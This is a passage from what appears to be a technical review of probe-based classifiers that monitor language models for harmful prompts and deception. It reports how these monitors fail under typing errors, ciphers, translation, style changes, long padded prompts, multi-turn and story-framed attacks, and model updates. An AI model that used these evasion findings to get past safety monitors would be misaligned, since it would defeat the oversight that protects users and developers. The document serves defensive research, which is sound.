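- making the same kind of error in an earlier word

The edits changed 3.3 characters per message on average.

| Measure | Original text | With typing errors |
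|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 99.5% | 96.7% |

On the edited texts, the probe's AUC fell by only 0.55 points on a 100-point scale, but the share of malicious prompts it missed at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. The team had already reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1% on these texts, so moving it can't restore the original performance.

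A few characters can have this much effect because an error changes the representation sharply, but only near the error. In three language models, hitting a neighbouring key rotated the vector at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average. Ten tokens later, the effect was below 15% of its original size, so a probe that reads only the last token is most sensitive to errors at the end of a message. In Llama, an error ten tokens earlier rotated the last token's vector by 4.7°. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated it by 7.9°, and replacing it with a slash rotated it by 26.4°. For comparison, the vectors of two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average.

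### Why the errors caused more misses than false alarms

Malicious prompts fell below the threshold more readily than harmless ones rose above it. The probe's score estimates the probability that a prompt is malicious. The median change in score was about zero for both classes, but the most affected 5% of malicious prompts lost at least 0.49, while the most affected 5% of harmless prompts gained at least 0.185. For example, a loss of 0.49 takes a malicious prompt from 0.90 to 0.41, below a threshold of 0.5, but a gain of 0.185 takes a harmless prompt only from 0.05 to 0.235.

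The threshold's position adds to the imbalance. On the original text, it flagged 1% of harmless prompts and missed 2.6% of malicious ones. If the scores in each class were normal with standard deviation 1, the threshold would be 2.33 above the harmless mean but only 1.94 below the malicious mean. Moving every score 0.5 towards the threshold would then raise misses from 2.6% to about 7.5% and false alarms from 1% to about 3.4%.

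This doesn't explain why the malicious scores moved further. A prompt may get a high score because it contains signs of an attack and a low score because it lacks them. A typing error can easily obscure such a sign but will rarely create one.

### Repairing the probe

The attempted repairs help identify the cause. A small neural network applied to the same last token lost 12.5 points of recall, about as much as the linear probe, so a nonlinear rule alone doesn't help. Retraining the linear probe on texts with random typing errors raised its recall on the edited texts from 85.4% to 93.8%, with no loss on the original texts. Much of the information needed to catch the missed texts was therefore still linearly readable at the last token, but the original weights used it poorly. The remaining loss may occur because some information doesn't reach that token in a readable form.

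Reading a later token worked better. The team added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retrained the probe to read the end of that text, much as David and Fomin did with their instruction to classify the input. Recall was 99.3% on the original texts and 98.7% on the edited ones. The model discards its computations for the added text before it replies, so the text doesn't affect the reply.

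Another repair is to combine scores or vectors from many tokens. The table shows the percentage-point change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, both for the errors above and for a harsher test with an error in every second word.

| Probe | Errors mostly near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
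| Small network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Small network, learned weighting of tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Small network, highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over tokens dilutes an isolated error, but errors spread throughout the message still affect the average. A probe that weights or selects tokens can rely on the less damaged ones.

Such errors sometimes change the language model's behaviour too. The team compared three models' replies to original and misspelled malicious prompts, using both kinds of error. In 27 of 294 pairs, the model switched between refusing and complying, and in 15 of those it went from refusing to complying. Most of these 15 involved errors in every second word. If the probe also misses such a prompt, neither the probe nor the model's refusal stops it.

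### Typing errors on unfamiliar datasets

The test texts for all these results came from the same 29 datasets as the training texts. When the team held out a whole dataset from training, the probes did much worse, even without typing errors. Averaged over the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless texts, AUC ranged from 0.814 for the linear probe to 0.918 for the probe with a learned weighting of tokens. The linear probe's AUC was 0.998 on test texts from the datasets it was trained on.

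The linear probe's average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was only 38.9%, even though the team reset the threshold for each dataset. A poorly placed threshold therefore can't fully explain the low recall, and the probe must also have been worse at ranking malicious texts above harmless ones.

Using a fixed threshold also caused problems. At 0.5, the linear probe caught 96% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench. It flagged fewer than 1% of Alpaca's harmless instructions, but over 99% of the texts in APIGen-MT, a dataset of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools.

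Typing errors lowered average recall on the seven datasets by only 3.5 points, partly because recall was already low. On BIPIA, a set of prompt injections, the probe caught only 2.4% of malicious texts even without typing errors. On SafeGuard, where it worked well, typing errors lowered recall from 93.5% to 85.4%. The added text raised average recall on unfamiliar datasets to 47.2%, but typing errors still lowered it by 4.5 points, so the near-complete protection against typing errors did not carry over to new datasets.

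### Translation

A probe trained in English can work in another language only if the network represents harm similarly in both. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tests this on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. It trains a linear probe on 450 English prompts and applies it to other languages without examples from them. It reports that detection gets worse in languages with fewer resources, such as training text. This decline appears when the harmless test prompts are *hard negatives*, which resemble harmful prompts, but is hidden when they are easier to tell apart from harmful ones.

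That pattern fits what Tsatsos found in English, where probes detected sensitive topics better than they detected harm. If translation preserves only the topic, a probe can still distinguish a request about explosives from a recipe, but it may no longer distinguish a request for help building a bomb from a question about bomb disposal.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also applies an English-trained probe unchanged to other languages, using literal translations and prompts adapted to the local culture. It treats lower confidence from the probe as a sign that the network represents harm separately in each language. But confidence also falls if translation lowers the scores of harmful and harmless prompts equally, in which case a new threshold would fix the problem. Measuring AUC would distinguish these cases.

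The study also measures the angles between refusal directions in different languages. Large angles would be weak evidence that detection fails, as Tsatsos's transferred probes showed.

Even if AUC drops, the network may still contain information about harm in the new language. As with Tan and colleagues' Tamil results, training a new probe on labelled text in that language would show whether harm is still linearly readable.

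### Ciphers, euphemisms and coded language

Ciphers provide the best evidence in this area that a language model's vectors can lack information about harm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on Llama 3.1 with text encoded in five ways, including swapping neighbouring characters, replacing each letter with another and writing characters as numbers. Without adaptation, the probes had AUCs of about 0.60. According to the paper, the language model can't interpret the ciphers, so its vectors contain no useful signal about harm.

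The explanation is plausible, but a low score from an unadapted probe doesn't prove it. A probe trained on encoded text might find some signal, such as word lengths or repeated patterns, even if the model doesn't understand the text. If the model can't decode a cipher, a new linear head won't recover the meaning. The operator would have to decode the text first or use a model that can read it.

Euphemisms and slang differ from ciphers because a language model may have learned their meaning. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) sorts coded language from TikTok and Bluesky posts by how it conceals its meaning, to help language models find posts that word lists miss. If a code word appeared often enough in training for the underlying network to learn its meaning, a linear classifier may be able to detect the harm from the network's vectors, and a few labelled examples might be enough to teach it to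 do so. The vector for a word invented after training may not reflect the word's meaning unless the surrounding text makes it clear.

Adding coded posts to the training data can also create a new surface cue. *Beyond Surface Forms* points out that vulnerable people use coded language to protect themselves, so its use doesn't by itself indicate harmful intent. If nearly all the coded posts in the training data are harmful, a classifier may learn to flag the coding and wrongly flag posts by the people it should protect. Including harmless coded posts as well might prevent this, similar to the matched pairs that Kale and Vishwanath used for attack formatting.

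### Paraphrases and writing styles

Klerings and colleagues found that their probes for harmful requests were about equally accurate across eight sentence forms. Two other studies from 2026 changed wording and style more extensively, but they tested probes for dishonesty and deception rather than harm, so their results are only indirect evidence about content classifiers.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five language models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then trained linear probes to distinguish the two copies by their internal vectors. On questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes' AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model. When Zolfaghari paraphrased 106 held-out questions,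 AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The drop was similar whether the paraphrase replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or came from translating the question into another language and back.

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the questions' phrasing. A misplaced threshold can't explain the drop in AUC. But the same probes had AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU, whose exam questions are worded quite differently. Probes that depended on the phrasing of the TruthfulQA questions should have failed there too.

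As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell these copies apart with AUCs of about 0.99 to 1.00. A nearly perfect score in the original experiment may therefore partly reflect that the vectors come from two different networks. Training a probe on paraphrases would show whether the distinction remains linearly readable in them, but it would need the same control.

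In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026; not the Kumar of the INLP experiments) kept the network fixed and changed the style of its answers. He first told Gemma 3 models of four sizes to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. Linear probes on the last token of each answer distinguished the two with AUCs of at least 0.998. He then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child, a robot and a formal academic.

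Average AUC over the eight styles was 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so erase more of the stylistic differences that the probes had learned to use.

To test a fix, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. AUC on the unseen styles averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the weakness comes from narrow training data, not from missing information in the representation.

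For the largest model, however, this experiment also used a different layer. The three figures below are averages over the same four unseen styles.

| Probe on the 27-billion model | Layer | AUC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Trained on plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Trained on plain answers and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came from changing the layer, before the probe was trained on any styled answers. Training on varied styles then raised AUC by another 0.062, which supports the view that some of the information was readable but poorly weighted. The probes at both layers scored nearly perfectly on plain answers, so a developer couldn't have used those scores to identify the more robust layer.

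The repaired probe also may not be detecting deception. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. On plain answers, the original probes flagged these correct answers as deceptive just as reliably as the false ones, with AUCs of at least 0.998 for both kinds on the two models Kumar checked. Kumar thinks it more likely that the probes, including those trained on several styles, respond to the effects of the instruction to deceive.

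## Performance against jailbreaks and in deployed systems

Attackers can keep changing a prompt until it works, so a classifier has to detect jailbreaks that its developers never saw. Academic experiments suggest that probes transfer poorly from one kind of jailbreak to another. Anthropic and Google DeepMind nevertheless report results good enough to use probes in their products.

### Attack methods absent from training

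Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compiled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open chat models and trained probes to predict whether the model would comply, using the vector of each prompt's last token, averaged over all layers. The results are only indirect evidence about content classifiers, which should also flag failed attempts.

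When the training and test prompts came from the same methods, the probes were right on over 80% of prompts for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. Average accuracy was 41% to 64% for four of the models and 74% to 79% for the fifth, Ministral, which had no safety fine-tuning. Small neural networks and transformers did not consistently do better than linear probes.

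Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the representation. The probes may instead have learned to recognise the jailbreak methods. Some methods work far more often than others, so a probe that identifies the method can predict success fairly well, but not for a method missing from its training data. Fomin's probes could use a similar shortcut when knowing which dataset a prompt came from was enough to predict its label.

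It's also unclear how much of the drop a new threshold would fix, because the transfer test measured accuracy, not AUC. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on how well the probe ranks prompts. For example, the most successful method against Gemma worked on 35% of requests. A probe that predicted success for every prompt made with that method would be 35% accurate, and one that always predicted failure would be 65% accurate, though neither ranks the prompts.

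### How Anthropic trains its probe

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is designed to detect assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It scores the conversation as Claude writes each token of a reply. It differs from a basic linear probe in three ways.

It reads every layer. The Anthropic team joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector, so the score at token *t* is

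z_t = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ·x_ℓ,t + b,

where x_ℓ,t is the vector at layer *ℓ* and w_ℓ contains that layer's weights. Averaging the layers, as Kirch and colleagues did, forces every layer to share the same weights, and evidence that points in different directions at different layers can then cancel out. Reading all layers is still cheap. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the team estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

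During training, the probe also smooths its scores by replacing each one with the average over the last 16 tokens, written z̄_t, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. When the probe is in use, it smooths them with an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number.

The third change is to the training loss. Each label describes a whole conversation, but the probe must score a reply before it is complete. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate for it. The Anthropic team instead weights the loss at each token by

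a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ),

and minimises Σ_t a_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where *y* is the label, ℓ is log loss and τ is 1. Tokens with high scores get nearly all the weight.

If a short conversation has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the first two tokens each get 0.1% of the weight and the third gets 99.8%.

| Label of the conversation | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
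| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

Calling the beginning of a harmful conversation harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's loss, but a single confident false alarm in a harmless conversation dominates the loss. This loss suits a system in which one flag stops the reply.

### The test on red-team conversations

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations by red-teamers, people who try to break a system to find its weaknesses. None of these red-teamers had conversations in the training data. The team set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. An attack counted as successful if a language-model grader judged the reply harmful and the classifier never flagged it.

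When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. It performed worse with fewer layers, with the smoothing or the weighted loss removed, and with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens.

The probe performed better than the smaller of two separate language-model classifiers and nearly as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, a weakness that may not show up in a false-positive rate measured on everyday conversations.

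Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than using either alone. Averaging the two language-model classifiers helped less, probably because their scores were more strongly correlated, so they made more of the same mistakes. In the normal model from earlier, suppose each of two classifiers gives harmless inputs scores from N(0, 1) and harmful inputs scores from N(3, 1), so that each alone catches 75% of harmful inputs at a 1% false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, their average catches 97% if their errors are independent, but 80% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

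The team chose the best weights for each pair using the test set, which slightly inflates the combinations' scores. Equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier, so choosing weights on the test set probably doesn't explain the gain.

### From a cheap probe to a deployed system

Anthropic first became interested in probes as a way to save compute. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. Linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, and they required almost no extra compute. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer worked slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the guarded model. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were altered versions of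 a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, and another 2,500 came from red-teamers who had targeted other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse when attacked directly.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* first scores every conversation with the probe. It sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier and then combines the two scores. In a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system's refusal rate was 0.05%. The system used about an eighth as much compute as an earlier two-stage system without probes.

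Red-teamers then spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get the new system to answer eight target questions. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their attacks got it to answer all eight in that much detail.

This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that adding the probe helped. Red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-stage system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and a Poisson calculation gives a 48% chance of finding one or none.

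A two-stage design also makes the probe's blind spots more important, because the stronger classifier never processes a harmful conversation that scores low on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that attackers need only find text that reliably passes the weaker stage.

### Which changes broke the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and known jailbreaks. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless code.

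| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
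| Attention, highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. An *attention probe* was supposed to help. It first passes each token's vector through a small neural network, whose output at token *j* is y_j, and then computes

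Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j).

The learned vector *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and *v* determines the token's score. The full probe adds up several such terms with different vectors.

This is still an average, so enough harmless text can dilute the effect of the harmful tokens. Suppose a harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one. Forty harmful tokens then have 75% of the total weight in a 2,000-token prompt, but less than 1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

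Taking the maximum over tokens avoids the dilution but causes false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to produce a misleadingly high score. If each harmless token had a one-in-ten-million chance of crossing the threshold, a probe would flag 0.01% of harmless 1,000-token texts and 8.6% of harmless 900,000-token texts. One probe design that used the maximum flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

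The design that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two ideas by computing an attention-weighted average in every ten-token window and using the highest one. The window is short enough to preserve the signal of a brief attack, and averaging within it reduces the effect of isolated spikes. The probe missed 3% of long attacks without training on any long prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better on those attacks, but training was 22 times as expensive.

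No design did well on every test. The linear probe with running averages seems to do well on multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe flagged only 11% of those conversations but missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

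The table probably understates how well linear probes can perform. On other classification datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. The team attributes the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. Better training wouldn't stop averaging from diluting the signal from a short attack, but it might have reduced the errors on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

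Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind got good results from combining a probe with a language model. Its system used the probe's result when the score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

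### When the guarded model changes

A probe reads the internal vectors of a particular model, so updating that model can disrupt the probe even if users' prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim studied this problem by keeping probes and their thresholds fixed through updates to open models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update.

After the update, the false-positive rate had at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fallen by more than half in one. In those ten cases, the probe raised more false alarms but also caught more harmful prompts. The case where the rate fell was more dangerous, because the probe missed more harmful prompts. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The probe still ranked prompts almost as well, with AUC falling only from 0.978 to 0.973, so AUC alone would not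 have revealed the drop.

Most of the change in false alarms came from changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores. Suppose these scores follow N(0, 1) and the threshold is 2.33, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update turns every score *s*, harmful or harmless, into 0.8 + 1.5s, AUC stays the same but the false-positive rate rises to 15%. In the second half of the study, for which Shire and Kim preregistered their predictions, the mean and spread accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 measurements across layers, including 17 of the 22 where the rate had clearly moved.

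Some updates seem riskier than others. In the first half of the study, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second half, which mostly covered later updates to chat models, it did in only two of nine. The two halves also formatted prompts differently, so the type of update may not explain the gap. In a more controlled experiment on one Mistral model, fine-tuning on safety data moved the false-positive rate several times further from its target than fine-tuning on general instructions. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

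The operator can easily correct the false-positive rate by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting a new threshold from their scores, which requires no labelling. In the nine cases of the first half, this brought the rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the case with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe had much the same trouble, so a more complex rule doesn't prevent the problem.

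### Why the companies' probes look stronger

Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 43% of harmful requests from new datasets, and Tsatsos's probes flagged many harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic's probe let through about 1.4% of attacks and had a much lower false-positive rate. Several differences could explain the gap.

The variety of the training data is probably a better explanation than the amount. Anthropic's probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available examples, and Google DeepMind's best probes needed only a few thousand. The synthetic prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used included jailbreak templates, ciphers and many languages, while each of Wang and colleagues' probes was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The Gemini results are direct evidence for the importance of variety, because adding long prompts to the training data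 reduced an attention probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to 1%.

Using all layers clearly helped Anthropic's probe, but the same design would carry a serious risk of overfitting on a dataset as small as the 450 prompts that Tsatsos used. By Anthropic's figures for Gemma 3 27B, the joined vector has about 188,000 numbers, and the probe needs a weight for each one.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Anthropic's probe covers one narrow area of harm and can use the model's reply as well as the request. Its false-positive rate was measured on everyday conversations, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. Tsatsos's probes also raised few false alarms on ordinary instructions. To compare the probes fairly, researchers would have to run them on the same requests, including harmless questions about chemistry and biology.

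Outsiders can't make that comparison for Claude or Gemini because they lack access to the models' internal vectors. Anthropic and Google DeepMind built the probes, chose the test data and decided what counted as a failure. Both teams disclose unfavourable results, which makes their reports more credible, but nobody else can rerun the experiments.

An attacker who knows the probe can optimise inputs or models to evade it, so tests with fixed attacks don't put an upper bound on its failure rate. Anthropic's red-teaming is more informative because the attackers could adapt, but the results still depend on who the attackers are. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions past the earlier two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

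## Whether probe and erasure measurements predict these failures

Probing for concepts and erasing them takes far less work than writing and checking thousands of disguised harmful texts. The results would be much more useful if they predicted which disguises get past a classifier.

That claim can be tested by taking harmful texts that a given classifier catches at a fixed threshold and changing only one surface cue *c*, such as the command form. The share of texts that the classifier then misses is e_c. A second quantity, m_c, is measured on ordinary data without any altered texts, and could be how accurately a probe can read the cue. The claim is that cues with a higher m_c also have a higher e_c. Another version of the claim is that the measurement should identify which of several classifiers will fail under the same alteration. Researchers have gathered evidence on both versions, but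 rarely with harmful text.

### Accuracy on ordinary data

A classifier can be accurate on held-out data from its training sources and still fail on data from other sources, as Wang and colleagues showed with probes that were over 98% accurate. Accuracies near 100% also vary too little to be useful for ranking. In *Latent Undertow*, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.01 across random splits of the 29 datasets, but 0.25 to 0.30 across datasets held out of training. The choice of held-out dataset affected accuracy more than the type of probe did.

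Where accuracy does vary, it may give a rough ranking of probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several probes for high-stakes conversations. They scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on data from the training source, and all scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on conversations from another source. The two best probes swapped places, falling from 0.996 to 0.755 and from 0.993 to 0.774, but still outscored the rest. A developer who picked either would have chosen reasonably well, but could not have predicted the size of the drop from its original score.

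Worst-group accuracy seems more promising because it measures accuracy on inputs that break the training correlation. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests it on models when the correlation between a text's source and its label changes in strength. Across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, worst-group accuracy before the change didn't reliably predict worst-group accuracy after it. Five runs are too few to show much more than that the relationship is unreliable.

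Image research suggests that better predictors may exist. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) found that conventional measures on the original images only weakly predicted performance on new classes of image, while some measures of the representation's geometry predicted it well. But that performance came from a new linear classifier trained for the new classes, so the result concerns how useful a representation will be for another task, not what an existing classifier will miss.

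### How easily a classifier could learn the cue

The best evidence for the claim comes from measuring how easily a cue can be extracted. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model's reliance on a feature depends on how easily a probe can extract it before fine-tuning and on how much evidence the training data provide for or against using it.

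Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested this idea on GPT-2. They rewarded the model for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had a target feature, and a negative one if it didn't. A spurious feature accompanied the target in training. They measured how easily each feature could be extracted using Voita and Titov's description length, which is shorter for features that a probe learns quickly. When the training data gave no reason to prefer either feature, the easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the more the models relied on it.

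They then added training prompts that had the spurious feature without the target. The harder the target was to extract, the more of these prompts GPT-2 needed before it stopped using the spurious feature to predict the target.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Description length, spurious ÷ target | Share of contrary prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
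| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Begins with a certain prefix | 0.19 | 50% |

A linear probe can behave in the same way. In the earlier example with mismatched training data, harm moved the representation by (1, 0) and sentence form moved it by (0, 2). Harmful commands scored −3, below the threshold of 0, so the probe missed them. If form had moved the representation by only (0, 0.5), the weights would have been (1, 0.5) and a harmful command would have scored 0.75, so the probe would have caught it even though the training data were just as mismatched.

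*MultiContrievers* (2024) summarises earlier research with similar results, including a finding that the extractability of gender predicts gender bias in classifiers of biographies. After training, however, how easily a cue can be extracted may not match how much the model relies on it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods for reducing a model's reliance on a cue can make the cue easier to extract. Consistent with this, Joshi and colleagues found that word overlap was as readable after balanced training as before.

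For a classifier with a frozen encoder, extractability alone can't predict blind spots. A head trained on matched pairs and one trained on mismatched data receive the same vectors, so every cue is equally extractable for both, yet their blind spots differ. A useful forecast would have to combine extractability with how often each cue accompanies harm in the head's training data. Cruz and colleagues varied both factors, but with one artificial cue at a time and in a model that generates text. Their toxicity experiment also used a text generator, so it didn't test toxicity detection.

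### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested whether a probe's accuracy (its *decodability*, measured by AUC) reveals how much it relies on a cue. Klein calls the concept that the probe should detect the target, *T*, and the correlated cue the nuisance, *N*. The main measure is

CF_N = (average change in score when an edit flips only N) / (average score with T − average score without T).

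The denominator comes from data in which *T* and *N* are uncorrelated. A value of 0 means changing the nuisance has no net effect on the score, and a value of 1 means it moves the score as far as changing the target would. The sign is positive if adding the nuisance moves the score towards the class it accompanied in training.

In one experiment, the target was whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the nuisance was whether it praised the food. The reviews come from CEBaB, a dataset in which people rewrote reviews to change only one aspect. Klein trained 70 linear probes on the vectors of each of two language models, using data in which opinions of food and service agreed in 90% of reviews. The best probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.966. Nine probes were statistically equivalent to it in AUC, but their sensitivity to food ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. For some of them, rewriting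 only the remarks about food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class.

Klein repeated the experiment with biographies and product reviews. The table gives the range of CF_N among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
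| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUC and CF_N ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to the nuisance in some settings and more sensitive in others. Checking that a probe responds to its target didn't show whether it was also sensitive to the nuisance. Every near-best service probe responded strongly to edits of the remarks about service, with an effect of 0.84 to 1.19 on the same scale, whatever its sensitivity to food.

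The product reviews also show that a cue's natural association with the target is a poor guide to how much a probe relies on it. Negation words appear in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. When Klein resampled the training data so that each cue accompanied negative reviews equally often, the probes relied on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. With uncorrelated training data, the net effect mostly disappeared in the biographies and product reviews, but some probes were still sensitive to opinions of food, with a sensitivity of up to 0.28.

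Another experiment, closer to content moderation, used toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. With correlated training data, near-best probes had sensitivities between 0.24 and 0.50, and they usually ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. The more accurate probes tended to do worse on that comparison, probably because relying on the mention improves accuracy when the test data contain the same correlation. The edits are less trustworthy in this experiment. Two language models checked each one, and both accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. Swaps often failed because changing the group also changed what the comment claimed.

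Klein measured changes in scores and didn't count missed texts, so the number of misses has to be calculated from the sensitivity. In the earlier normal model, harmful scores average 3 standard deviations above harmless ones, and the classifier catches 75% of harmful texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Removing a cue with a CF_N of 0.17 would lower harmful scores by 0.51 standard deviations and recall to about 57%. With a CF_N of 0.69, recall would fall to about 8%. The same sensitivity would cause fewer misses if the two classes were further apart, so a forecast also has to account for the distance to the threshold.

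### Why accuracy barely registers the cue

A simulation in Klein's appendix isolates the geometry. Each representation has the form

x = T·u + N·v + noise,

where *T* and *N* are 0 or 1, and *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1 in 256 dimensions. Their overlap is c = u·v. Suppose *T* and *N* are each present in half of the training inputs and have the same value in a share *ρ* of them. A probe that uses the difference between the class means then has the weights

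w = u + (2ρ − 1)v.

Adding the nuisance raises the score by w·v and adding the target raises it by w·u, so

CF_N = (w·v) / (w·u) = (c + 2ρ − 1) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)c).

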